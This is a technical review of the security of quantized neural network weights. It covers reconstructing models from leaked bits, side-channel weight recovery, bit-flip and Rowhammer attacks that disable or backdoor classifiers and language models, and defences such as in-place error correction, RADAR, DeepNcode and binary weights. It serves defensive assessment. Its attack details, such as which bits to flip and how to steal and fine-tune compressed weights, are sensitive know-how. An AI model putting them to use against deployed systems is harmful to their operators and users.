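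Even ordinary 8-bit codes can remain useful without their lower four bits. In *Precision on Demand*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-0.6B using only the top four bits of each code, with the missing bits again filled at the midpoint. The model solved 55.3% of 150 school mathematics problems, compared with 64.0% using all eight bits. When both versions continued the same text, they chose a different next token (a word or part of one) in only 3.8% of steps.

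This experiment is a generous model of a leak because the low-precision version kept its output layer in full 16-bit form, along with a scale and an offset for every 64 weights. It still required reading 72% as many bytes as the 8-bit version. Small groups also make the top bits more informative. In a group of 64 Gaussian weights, one standard deviation typically spans about 54 codes on this kind of grid, so a range of 16 codes is 0.3 standard deviations wide. In the layer with σ = 21, the same range covers 0.76 standard deviations. Assessors should therefore compare leaks by the width of the remaining range in standard deviations rather than by the number of bits read.

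### Why the recovery rate can mislead

Ghavami and colleagues define the recovery rate as the fraction of parameters exposed, but their reconstruction fills in individual missing bits. If an attacker has some weights in full and no bits of the others, closer-to-zero reconstruction sets every missing weight to 0, as all-zeros filling does.

The next table shows how much squared error remains after the best possible estimate in a Gaussian layer with σ = 21. An attacker who knows nothing and guesses 0 everywhere has an error of 100%.

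| What the attacker has read | Share of all bits | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom three bits of every weight | 37.5% | 100% |
| All eight bits of 37.5% of the weights | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Sign bit of every weight | 12.5% | 36% |
| Top three bits of every weight | 37.5% | 16% |

The bottom three bits reveal almost nothing about a weight's size, because codes that share them occur every eight steps across the whole range. The sign bits alone reveal more than a leak of complete weights containing three times as many bits. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (2022) similarly found that the sign bit contributed most to accuracy, followed by the two highest magnitude bits, while the lowest six bits could take any value with little effect. A leak report should therefore state which bit positions leaked in each layer as well as the total share of bits leaked.

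### Signs can't be guessed from the distribution

If weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, an attacker who knows a weight's exact magnitude but not its sign has no reason to prefer either sign. The estimate that minimizes squared error is then 0, the same as with no leaked bits, so 100% of the error remains. This happens in sign-magnitude storage when only the top bit is missing. In two's complement, the lower seven bits reveal the sign of nearly every weight, because the two possible codes are 128 apart and one is usually far too large in magnitude to be plausible.

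Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found very little pattern among the signs of neighbouring weights that could help infer missing ones. In the image classifiers ResNet18 and MLP-Mixer-B16 and the language model TinyLlama, blocks of signs had nearly the same singular values as blocks of random coin flips, which indicates little pattern across rows and columns. The estimated information per sign was close to one bit.

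These tests could miss weak local patterns, such as the correlations between neighbouring weights that Fortuin and colleagues found. For two jointly Gaussian weights with correlation ρ, the chance that they have the same sign is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that chance from 50% to about 60%, which is useful over many weights but far from reliable for any single weight.

The starting weights would be much more informative. Sakai and Ichikawa also trained a language model from scratch and found that most signs never changed from their random initial values. They explain that training updates are small, so a weight has to pass close to zero before it can change sign, and few weights do. An attacker who knew the initial weights could guess most of the final signs. The same probably applies to a private model fine-tuned from a public one, since fine-tuning usually moves weights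 less than training from scratch.

### Large weights and usable copies

Every estimate based on the distribution pulls large weights towards zero. If an attacker knows only the sign of a weight with code 127, the conditional mean gives an estimate of 17, and closer-to-zero reconstruction gives 0. The bit for 64 is valuable for large weights, even though it has little effect on the average error. If the attacker knows that this bit is 1 in a positive weight, the conditional mean rises to 69.

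Weights beyond three standard deviations contribute less than 3% of the total squared magnitude of a Gaussian layer, so their errors barely affect the average error. The network may depend on them more than that share suggests. Jonkus's clipping experiments showed that a smaller weight error can come with much lower accuracy, so the assessor should fill in the missing bits and measure the reconstructed model's accuracy.

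A reconstruction that fails this test may still be a useful starting point for training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that a thief can compress a language model far beyond the point where it works well, copy the smaller file, and then fine-tune it to recover performance at much lower cost than training from scratch. The comparison with leaked bits is imperfect, because a thief compressing a model can choose which information to keep, whereas a leak may leave gaps anywhere. It still suggests testing the reconstructed model again after fine-tuning it on as much data as an attacker could plausibly obtain.

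### Power measurements give noisier evidence

Power measurements give noisy evidence about the numbers a chip is processing, rather than exact values for some bits and nothing for others, so an attacker has to combine many measurements to identify a weight.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one floating-point weight from a microcontroller, with a success rate of 99% using 171 measurements and 100% from 263 onward. The conditions were favourable because the network had only 19 neurons, the researchers chose the input that the weight multiplied, and they had first taken 50,000 measurements with known weights on the same board. They also targeted the first multiplication of the first layer. In later layers, an attacker has to calculate the inputs from weights already recovered, so earlier mistakes can carry over.

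In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues examined whether such attacks can recover whole networks. They simulated power measurements of trained image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Their first simulations had no noise, but even then 150,000 measurements weren't enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer network exactly. Floating-point rounding often gave two neighbouring candidate weights the same running sum, so the two couldn't be distinguished from the measurements.

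An approximate copy was much easier to make. With 5,000 noise-free measurements, the reconstructed eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy of about 84%. VGG-11 needed 20,000 measurements, and 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number needed grew exponentially with depth, partly because the inputs to deeper layers vary less and so provide less evidence about the weights.

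Signs were also hard to determine here, because reversing every sign in a filter barely changes the pattern of power use when all the filter's inputs are zero or positive. The researchers could correct these reversals by checking whether the next layer made sense or, in the last layer, by testing a few labelled images.

The attack failed in the first layer under realistic noise. Qaiss and colleagues chose a noise level that reproduced the results of an earlier physical experiment, then simulated 12.24 million measurements of a trained EfficientNet-B0. They exactly recovered only 33.9% of the 864 first-layer weights and five (1.74%) of the 288 second-layer weights. The earlier experiment had looked more successful partly because it used random weights and assumed that the attacker already knew all preceding weights.

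These results suggest that stealing a whole network through power measurements is very difficult with current methods, but a partial success could still help an attacker. In the noise-free simulations, keeping the recovered early layers and retraining the rest took substantially less data than training a substitute from scratch. Qaiss and colleagues left integer weights to future work. Their findings give little reassurance about an 8-bit model whose memory leaks directly, because an attacker who reads a stored sign bit doesn't have to infer it from a noisy signal.

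## Judging which stored bits do most harm when changed

The sign bit carries more information about an 8-bit weight than any other bit, and flipping it changes the weight's value the most. The harm to the network depends on the size of that change, but also on the number format, the layer, and the inputs that the weight multiplies. The weight distribution predicts part of this harm well but can't predict other parts at all.

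### The size of a flip in an 8-bit code

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit two's complement code changes it by that bit's place value. Flipping the sign bit therefore always changes the code by 128, so a code of magnitude m ends up with magnitude 128 − m and the opposite sign.

| Code | After a sign flip |
|---|---|
| 3 | −125 |
| −5 | 123 |
| 66 | −62 |
| 127 | −1 |

Flipping the sign bit turns a weight near zero into one of the largest in the layer by magnitude, and reduces a weight near 127 to about zero. Most weights are near zero, so flipping the sign bit of a random weight nearly always produces a large one. In the Gaussian layer whose standard deviation spans 21 codes, this happens for 99.7% of the weights. If a flip is equally likely to hit any of the eight bits, the sign bit accounts for three quarters of the average squared change.

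Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, which under min-max quantization is slightly more than the layer's largest weight. If that weight lies six standard deviations from zero, every sign flip causes an error of about six standard deviations. In a layer as concentrated as ResNet18's appear to be, the error is about twelve. With the best 4-bit clipping for Gaussian weights, a sign flip changes the weight by eight steps, or only 2.7 standard deviations. Heavy tails make every sign flip in a layer worse, including flips of small weights.

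An error in one weight also does more harm when the channel has fewer weights. In a channel with 576 weights, the square of a six-standard-deviation error is 6.3% of the weights' total squared magnitude. If the inputs are independent with zero mean and equal variance, the channel's output then has a signal-to-error ratio of 12 dB, about what 4-bit min-max quantization gave in the earlier example. For the same error in a depthwise channel with nine weights, the squared error is four times the squared signal.

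### Sign and exponent flips in floating-point weights

A sign flip in a floating-point weight moves it by twice its magnitude, so 0.031 becomes −0.031. In a Gaussian layer, half of all sign flips move the weight by less than 1.35 standard deviations, but a weight six standard deviations from zero moves by twelve standard deviations, so for sign flips the largest changes are in the tails of the distribution.

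Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which becomes about 5 × 10³⁷. The next three exponent bits are normally 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing, which is no worse than deleting it. Flipping the bit after those can still do harm when it is 0, because the weight is then multiplied by 256. In a Gaussian layer with a standard deviation of 0.02, this bit is 0 in about 30% of the weights. A weight of 0.005 would become 1.28, or 64 standard deviations. Flipping a fraction bit changes the weight by at most half its original value.

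*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the expected error in a weighted sum when every stored bit flips independently with the same probability. If w′ is the weight after the flips and x its input, the expected squared error is:

Σ xᵢ² · Var(wᵢ′) + (Σ xᵢ · (E[wᵢ′] − wᵢ))²

The first term measures the spread of the damaged weights, and the second measures how far their averages shift. Flips in exponent bits contribute the most to both. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight with a magnitude of at least 1 but less than 2 produces an infinity or an invalid number (NaN). The calculation leaves these values out, so it understates the risk for those weights.

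Hong and colleagues measured the effect of single bit flips on 19 image classifiers. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. On eight small MNIST networks, they tested every bit of every parameter. On five ImageNet networks, they tested only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every damaging flip whose direction they recorded changed a 0 to a 1.

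The bell shape explains why the share is close to half. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them huge. About half of the weights are positive. A huge positive weight produces a huge activation, whereas a huge negative one usually produces a negative output, which these networks replace with zero. The exception among the 19 networks let negative outputs through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable, which supports this explanation.

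Hong and colleagues considered single sign flips harmless because they change a typical weight by at most 2. They didn't test sign flips on their ImageNet networks, and later results show that a few such flips can be very damaging.

### A few sign flips among many harmless ones

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) tested sign flips on 48 ImageNet classifiers. For many architectures, even 100,000 random sign flips didn't consistently reduce accuracy. But ten flips among the largest weights in the first ten layers removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of the 48 networks.

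The argument for choosing large weights uses the curvature H of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises around a trained weight. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so a change Δw raises the loss by about ½H(Δw)². Flipping the sign of a weight changes it by Δw = −2w, which raises the loss by about 2Hw². If the curvature is similar throughout a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most harm. This approximation holds for small changes and ignores interactions between weights, so it can suggest how to rank the weights but not how much damage a flip would do.

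A weight's location can matter far more than its magnitude. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier whose largest weights are in its later layers, flipping the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13% of the accuracy, while flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers removed 93.9%. Early filters detect edges and textures on which all later layers depend. An assessor who looked only at the network's largest weights would therefore have missed the more harmful change.

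The damage from several flips isn't the sum of their separate effects either. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. Adding a third reduced the accuracy loss to 47% when it was in the same filter as one of the first two, but increased it to 94% when it was in a different filter. Two errors in one filter can partly cancel because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and an edge detector has large weights of opposite sign.

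Results for individual networks need careful interpretation. Galil and colleagues report that eight flips chosen by magnitude removed 99.7% of ResNet-50's accuracy in one comparison, but ten removed only 51.9% in another, perhaps because the comparisons used different trained copies. A single flip chosen by a ranking that also uses gradients from one random input removed 99.4%. They describe one set of comparisons as covering 8-bit models, but the results for their own method in that set are almost identical to those at full precision. A sign flip changes integer and floating-point weights by different amounts, so this match is poor evidence about integer weights.

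They also found that sign flips often did more damage than top-exponent flips in image classifiers, even though a top-exponent flip changes a weight's magnitude by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Ten sign flips removed 96% of EfficientNet-B0's accuracy, while ten exponent flips removed 37%. In ResNet-18, exponent flips did more damage, removing 99.9% of accuracy compared with 71% for sign flips. Exponent flips may have been less damaging in some networks because the experiment chose the largest weights. Any weight of magnitude 2 or more already has a top exponent bit of 1, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight to almost zero. Negative weights could also have weakened the effect of exponent flips, as in Hong and colleagues' networks.

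Language models were more sensitive to exponent flips. On 50 mathematics problems, flipping one selected exponent bit reduced each of three models' scores to 0%. Even one random exponent flip in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its score from 78% to 6%, whereas 27 random sign flips in the same blocks left it at 70%.

### Searching with gradients

Rakin and colleagues used gradients to find the 13 bit flips that disabled an 8-bit ResNet-18. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, changing that weight by a small amount Δw changes the loss by about g · Δw. The search uses this estimate to shortlist bits in each layer. Because a flip can change a weight by 128 steps, too much for the estimate to be reliable, the search then measures the actual loss after flipping the candidates and keeps the flip that raises it most. The next round starts from the damaged network.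 The search needs all the weights and a batch of suitable images. In the same network, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, ran this search 100 times on each of two 8-bit networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 were sign flips, as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of the flips were in weights with codes between −32 and 32, and Li and colleagues conclude that the search is more likely to select small weights.

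Their counts don't support that conclusion, because most weights are small anyway. In ResNet-20, 84% of the selected weights were in this range, and a Gaussian layer with a standard deviation of 21 codes would have about 87% of its weights there. In ResNet-18, the share was 96%, but Guan and colleagues found 99.66% of an 8-bit ResNet18's codes in this range. By that comparison, the search chose larger weights about 13 times as often as random selection would have. The comparison is rough, since Guan and colleagues pooled all layers and used another copy of the network, but it is enough to show that small size alone doesn't indicate that changing a weight will do more harm.

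The direction of the flips is more informative. In ResNet-18, 897 of the 1,000 flips changed a sign bit from 1 to 0, which turns a small negative weight into a large positive one. Most layers receive inputs that are zero or positive, so a large positive weight raises the output, and the activation function doesn't cut off the increase. Hong and colleagues' floating-point networks were more vulnerable to large positive weights for the same reason.

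### B3FA's ranking by filter norm and magnitude

B3FA, the attack for which Ghavami and colleagues developed closer-to-zero reconstruction, needs neither images nor a complete copy of the weights. It scores each filter by dividing its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) by its number of weights. It then selects the largest weight in the highest-scoring filter for a sign flip, updates the score and repeats the process.

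On MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100, 20 bit flips cut accuracy from 69.84% to 8.1% when the attacker had recovered 80% of the parameters. At 60% recovery, 20 flips left accuracy at about 50%, and it took 100 to reduce it to about 8%. ResNet50 was more resistant. At 60% recovery, 100 flips reduced its accuracy, also on CIFAR-100, from about 75% to 40%.

Ghavami and colleagues also compared B3FA with the gradient search on ResNet50. At 90% recovery, B3FA's first 20 flips lowered accuracy by 44 points, while 100 flips from the gradient search lowered it by at most 2. This comparison was unfair to the gradient search because the unread bits were filled at random. In the Gaussian layer, the resulting mean squared error is 2.4 times the mean squared weight, mostly because of wrong sign bits. The search therefore calculated gradients for a network that consisted largely of noise. When both methods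 had all the weights, their results were comparable, which is better evidence that the ranking itself works.

### Why magnitude should matter when every sign flip is equally large

Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit integer weight with step size Δ raises the loss by about ½H(128Δ)². This increase does not depend on the weight's magnitude, so the curvature argument for floating-point weights fails for integers. Within a layer, the formula gives no reason to choose a large weight over a small one.

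Ghavami and colleagues give a different reason, which assumes that the selected weight has a code between 96 and 128, so that flipping its sign bit brings it close to zero and weakens an important filter. With one step size per layer, however, only the layer's largest weight is sure to reach 127. In a typical channel of 576 Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 21 codes, the largest code is about 66, and a flip changes it to −62, reversing the weight rather than bringing it close to zero. With a standard deviation of 10.8 codes, the largest would be about 34, and the flip would nearly triple its magnitude.

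The filter score probably matters more than the choice of weight. Ghavami and colleagues divide each filter's norm by its number of weights, n, to compare filters of different sizes fairly, but this favours small filters. For weights with standard deviation σ, the norm is about σ√n, so dividing by n gives σ/√n, whereas dividing by √n would have removed the effect of size. At equal spread, a first-layer filter with 27 weights scores 4.6 times as high as one with 576, and a depthwise filter with nine weights scores eight times as high. A single flip affects a larger share of a small filter, and Galil and colleagues found some of the worst damage in first-layer filters. MobileNetV2 has many depthwise filters, which may be why it collapsed so quickly.

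Filters with large weights also tend to be in layers with large step sizes, where a change of 128 steps alters the real value more. A large weight may indicate an important input, but it can equally serve to amplify a weak one. Flipping bits in the smallest weights of the same filters would help separate these explanations. If that did as much damage, B3FA would work mainly because it finds vulnerable filters, and the size of the individual weight would hardly matter.

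### The small tensors that stay in high precision

Quantized networks still store some numbers at higher precision than 8 bits, and the distribution of the weights doesn't describe them. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in these high-precision tensors with random flips in the quantized weights. In a ResNet18 that classified 95.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, one flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of 0 for one flip in a quantized weight tensor.

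They also measured the squared change in the class scores of six convolutional networks. Depending on the network, this change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias tensor as for a flip in a typical weight tensor.

The bias format explains most of this gap. An integer network adds up the products of weights and inputs in a 32-bit integer and stores the bias as a 32-bit code on the same scale. With 576 weights and 8-bit inputs, the sum can't exceed about 9.3 million, and each of the top eight bits of the bias represents more than that. If the weights have a standard deviation of 21 codes and the inputs are independent with a root-mean-square of 40, the sum is typically about 20,000. Each of the top 17 bits represents more than this, so slightly more than half of random bit flips in the bias would change it by more than the channel's typical sum. The layer then clips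 the result to its 8-bit range, which can leave the channel stuck at one end of that range for every image.

Flipping a bit in a weight does less harm because the weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies. The flip also can't change the weight by more than 128 small quantization steps.

Abumandour and colleagues used this difference to design CoarseHammer, an attack that flips arbitrary bits in the high-precision tensors without knowing any parameter values. In tests that assumed every chosen bit could be flipped, up to 32 flips reduced six convolutional networks to the level of random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. Four language models, which keep normalization weights in floating point, fell to that level in at least 81.5% of runs with up to 64 flips. They needed more flips because many landed in fraction bits.

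Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't remove this weakness. CoarseHammer still succeeded in 94.6% of runs on ResNet18 with 4-bit weights. Hong and colleagues found that 49% of the parameters were vulnerable in a floating-point version of LeNet5, a small MNIST classifier, but none were in an 8-bit version. Their quantizer converted the parameters in all layers to 8 bits, apparently including the biases, so that network may have had no high-precision tensors to damage. They also tested only single flips. Their result supports fully 8-bit storage in one small network but doesn't show that a typical quantized model is safe.

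### Why the two tests of B3FA disagree

Abumandour and colleagues also tested B3FA, which reduced accuracy to random guessing only on ResNet8, and in at most 2% of runs. Their tests differed from Ghavami and colleagues' in almost every respect, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

| | Ghavami and colleagues | Abumandour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | MobileNetV2, VGG16, ResNet50 | ResNet8, ResNet18, ResNet50, DenseNet121, MobileNetV1, DS-CNN |
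| Share of the model known | 50% to 100% | 90% |
| Bits available | Those the ranking selected | Only sign bits that the simulated memory could flip |
| Largest number of flips | 100 | 32 |
| Step size | One per layer | One per channel |
| Measure | Accuracy after a given number of flips | Share of runs at or below random-guess accuracy |

The choice of measure alone could change whether an attack counts as successful. B3FA's best-known result, 8.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, would count as a failure in the newer test, because random guessing among the dataset's 100 equally common classes gives 1%. Abumandour and colleagues also tried a weaker criterion, a loss of a tenth of the original accuracy. By that criterion, B3FA outperformed CoarseHammer in one of the 24 combinations of network and memory. B3FA could therefore do some harm under these limits, though it rarely disabled a network completely.

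The memory limits restricted which bits B3FA could flip more than how many, since up to 32 flips still took place. B3FA had to skip highly ranked weights whenever the simulated memory couldn't flip their sign bits. Abumandour and colleagues don't report how B3FA performed on the same networks without this restriction, so it is unclear whether the ranking was poor or the available bits were. CoarseHammer was less exposed to the restriction because any bit in its target tensors would do.

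Using a separate step size for each channel probably also protected the newer networks. Flipping a weight's sign bit changes that weight by about the size of the largest weight that shares its step size. When the step size is set per channel instead of per layer, flips therefore cause smaller changes in channels with a narrow range of weights.

For someone assessing a deployed model, the newer test is closer to an attack on real memory, but the older one better estimates the damage if the attacker can flip the chosen bits. Neither test establishes a safe limit for another network.

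### Sampling flips in a real model

Testing every bit is rarely practical. Hong and colleagues estimated that a complete test of VGG16 on ImageNet would take about 942 days on their computers, so they sampled parameters and used a tenth of the validation images.

Sampling bits uniformly is a poor choice for a quantized model because few of the flips may land in its high-precision tensors. In the convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits. At 99.8%, a sample of 20,000 random flips would include only about 40 in the high-precision tensors, so the average damage would look small even if nearly all 40 were disastrous. It is better to sample each tensor and bit position separately, then weight the results by the number of bits in each group to estimate the risk from random faults.

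A median loss of zero for flips in quantized weights means that at least half of the sampled flips did no measurable harm, but it doesn't rule out a few very harmful ones. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the 13 bits that Rakin and colleagues found. An assessor concerned about deliberate attacks should also run a gradient search on the complete model, including its biases and normalization weights.

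## Protecting stored weights with what is known of their distribution

In most 8-bit weights, the second-highest bit repeats the sign bit. A defender can use that bit to store information that protects the other bits, or retrain the network so that flipping a bit changes the weight less. The measured gains from these defenses depend heavily on which attack the researchers tested.

### Check bits inside the weights

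Error-correcting memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. This lets it correct any single wrong bit in a block and detect any two. Guan and colleagues get the same protection without extra memory by storing the check bits inside the weights. A 64-bit block holds eight weights. If the first seven have codes between −64 and 63, the second bit of each repeats its sign bit and can hold a check bit instead. These seven check bits are enough to protect the remaining 57 bits.

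The code 22, for example, is 00010110 in binary. If the check bit stored in its second place is 1, the memory holds 01010110, which would normally mean 86. When the chip reads the block, it first corrects any error and then copies the sign bit into the second place, which restores 00010110. If a fault has flipped the sign, the memory holds 11010110. The chip corrects this to 01010110 and copies the sign bit, which again gives 22. Even if the correction fails, copying the wrong sign gives −42, an error of 64 instead of 128.

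Only the eighth weight in each block is allowed to be large, but large weights occur about equally often in all eight places. Guan and colleagues therefore retrain the network, and after each batch they clamp the codes in the first seven places to the range −64 to 63. All the networks recovered their 8-bit accuracy almost completely. After one training step, SqueezeNet scored 31.4% before clamping and 11.5% after it, although only 0.22% of its original codes had a magnitude of 64 or more. It needed 46,000 steps to reach 57.1%, its normal 8-bit accuracy.

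When random faults flipped one bit in 10,000, ResNet18 lost 4.35% of its accuracy without protection and nothing measurable with in-place correction. At one bit in 1,000, it lost 73% without protection, 2.96% with in-place correction and 2.80% with ordinary error-correcting memory. These losses can't be in percentage points, because 73 is more than the network's reported accuracy of 69%. At the higher fault rate, about 2,800 of the network's 1.46 million blocks would contain two or more flips, which the code can't correct.

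These tests covered only random faults. If an attacker flips three bits in one block, the code treats them as a single error and changes a fourth bit. The method also needs a spare bit in seven of every eight weights, and a weight has one only when its second bit matches its sign. With the best 4-bit clipping for Gaussian weights, only 81% of weights meet this condition, so forcing seven in every eight into the smaller range would alter about a sixth of the layer's weights.

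### Range checks and checksums

If training keeps every code between −64 and 63, any code whose top two bits differ must be wrong. This range check needs no extra memory and catches a single flip in either of those bits. It misses flips in the lower six bits and doesn't show which of the top two bits is wrong.

Setting a suspect weight to zero is a reasonable repair because most weights are near zero. Guan and colleagues tested this repair with one parity bit per weight, which detects any single bit flip. When one bit in 1,000 was flipped, the repair reduced ResNet18's accuracy loss from 73% to 4.35%. Replacing the faulty weight with the average of its neighbours worked less well.

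RADAR, a method by Li and colleagues, uses two check bits for a whole group of weights. It adds up the group's codes and stores the bits of the sum that represent 128 and 256. A single sign flip changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the first bit. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256 and so change the second bit, but two flips in opposite directions cancel out.

To keep attackers from exploiting this, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which codes to add and which to subtract, and it forms groups from weights that are far apart in memory. Attackers then can't plan a pair of flips that cancel, although a random pair in the same group still cancels about half the time.

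If the check bits don't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after ten bit flips chosen by gradient search.

| Network | Weights per group | Before attack | After attack | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 66.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79 | 0.18 | 60.69 |
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 81.07 |
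| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15 | 18.01 | 61.32 |

Squared weight error alone would not predict the recovery. In a Gaussian layer with a standard deviation of 21 codes, zeroing 512 weights causes about 14 times as much squared error as one sign flip. But the zeroed weights are spread over many channels, so each channel loses only a few mostly small weights, whereas a flip puts one very large weight into a single channel.

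RADAR detected 96.1% of the flips in ResNet-18, which is roughly the rate expected from its design. In that network, 87 of every 1,000 flips were not sign flips. If most of those were in the bit for 64, about 4% of all flips would go undetected, because a flip in that bit changes the stored check bits only about half the time.

With groups of 512 weights, the check bits for ResNet-18 take 5.6 KB, and checking them adds 1.8% to the running time. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum, would need 36.4 KB and add about 10%. An attacker can avoid the sign bits by flipping the next most significant bit, but on ResNet-20 it took about 30 of these flips to do as much damage as ten sign flips. Li and colleagues suggest a third check bit to protect against this attack.

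RADAR also has to keep its check bits where an attacker can't change them, because otherwise one more flip, in the check bits themselves, would defeat it (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024, *DeepNcode*). The same paper cites HASHTAG, which compares hashes of the network, as detecting every attack on ResNet-18 with only 1.8 KB of storage. A checksum designed around the sign bit therefore doesn't necessarily need the least storage.

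### Longer codewords for likely targets

Velčický and colleagues protect weights by making each change require more bit flips. They first ran 7,500 attacks on 4-bit and 8-bit classifiers, using three published methods, and tallied which values changed. The sign bit changed in 71.4% of the 147,106 altered weights in the 4-bit classifiers and in 80.4% of the 158,310 in the 8-bit classifiers.

DeepNcode then replaced each code with a longer codeword, chosen so that two codes differing only in the sign bit get codewords that differ in as many bits as possible. In ordinary 4-bit storage, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111. In DeepNcode's 7-bit version, −1 is 1000110 and 7 is 0111001, so an attacker has to flip all seven bits to turn one into the other.

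With the encoding, the attacks needed on average 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips at 4 bits and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many at 8 bits. The encoding doesn't affect accuracy or require retraining, but it increases memory use by 75% to 125% at 4 bits and by 50% to 75% at 8 bits. In one 4-bit network, the gradient search needed only 3.7 times as many flips, partly because a fifth of its changes already flipped several bits in the same weight.

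These averages probably overstate the protection. Velčický and colleagues took the changes that attacks had made to ordinary networks and calculated how many flips the same changes would need under the new encoding. An attacker who knew the encoding would look for changes that needed fewer flips. Turning −1 into 7 takes seven flips, but turning it into 6 takes only three and probably does nearly as much damage. The guaranteed minimum is three or four flips per changed weight, depending on the encoding.

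Decoding adds about 37% to the time of a single ResNet-20 run, so the paper suggests decoding only once every 1,000 runs. The decoded weights would then have to be stored between decodings, and in ordinary memory they would be as exposed as weights that were never encoded.

The decoder can also raise an alarm when it finds an invalid codeword. Velčický and colleagues estimate that an attack on the 4-bit ResNet-20 would take 11 seconds, which leaves time for regular checks. However, they multiplied the 36 flips by an assumed speed of 0.31 bits per second when they should have divided, which gives nearly two minutes. The assumed speed also comes from an attack that read memory, so neither time is a sound basis for choosing how often to check.

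### Binary and clustered weights

The stronger defence in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) changes the distribution itself by training networks with binary weights, which take only two values, such as +a and −a. The histogram becomes two spikes, and if the two values are equally common, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. A bit flip changes a weight by 2a, which is twice the layer's root-mean-square weight, whereas a sign flip in the earlier 8-bit Gaussian layer changes a weight by six times that layer's root-mean-square weight.

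Disabling a protected ResNet-20 took 19.3 times as many bit flips as disabling an ordinary one, and disabling a protected VGG-11 took 480.1 times as many. But binary networks are usually less accurate. RA-BNN, a method that Rakin and others published in 2021, makes both weights and activations binary and adds channels to recover some of the lost accuracy. It reached 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary binary network and about 70% for the 8-bit ResNet-18 in RADAR's tests. After 5,000 bit flips, RA-BNN's accuracy fell to 37.1% and the ordinary binary network's to 4.3%.

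Piecewise clustering is a milder version of the same idea. A penalty during training pulls a layer's positive weights towards one value and its negative weights towards another, so the bell-shaped distribution splits into two peaks with few weights near zero. In one experiment in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), clustering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.16% to 91.01%. Velčický and colleagues cite a result in which attacking an 8-bit ResNet-20 took only 2.09 times as many bit flips with clustering as without it.

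*ZeBRA* (2021) says clustering is meant to avoid the large change caused by flipping a small weight's sign bit. But a sign-bit flip changes every weight in an 8-bit layer by the same amount, so clustering can reduce the relative size of that change only by bringing the largest weights closer to the typical ones. The kurtosis penalty described earlier should do this too, since a sign-bit flip in a uniform layer changes a weight by only about 1.75 standard deviations.

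Clustering and binary weights do less against attacks with a specific goal. *T-BFA* (2020) redirects images of one class to another. Clustering doubled the number of bit flips the attack needed, and binary weights increased it about fivefold, but the attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time with at most a few tens of flips. *Bit-by-Bit* presents an attack designed for binary networks and reports that it is highly effective with few flips.

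*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) tested a backdoor attack, which makes a network misclassify images containing a chosen pattern. Binary weights stopped it, mainly because the smaller model occupied fewer memory pages and the attack could flip no more bits than there were pages. Weight clustering didn't protect a ResNet32 from lost accuracy or targeted errors.

### Weight reconstruction

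Some of the researchers behind RADAR proposed weight reconstruction in 2020. The network recalculates its weights in small groups while running, so that an error in one weight is reduced or spread across its neighbours. The method also limits how far a weight can lie from the rest of its group, which trims the tails of the histogram. *DNN-Defender* (2023) describes the drawback as computationally demanding training or reduced performance.

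Spreading an error of 128 evenly over eight weights leaves an error of 16 in each and cuts the total squared error to an eighth. But if all eight inputs are equal, the output error does not change. The method therefore works best if it also limits the size of the error, or if the inputs differ in sign.

### Verifying a network against bit flips

All of these results depend on the attacks that researchers tried. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead try to prove that no flip within a given limit can change a network's answer. Their tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a parameter with the range of values it could have after an attack. For example, flipping one bit of the 4-bit code −1 can produce 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool then calculates the range of possible outputs, and the proof is complete if the correct class always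 scores highest within that range.

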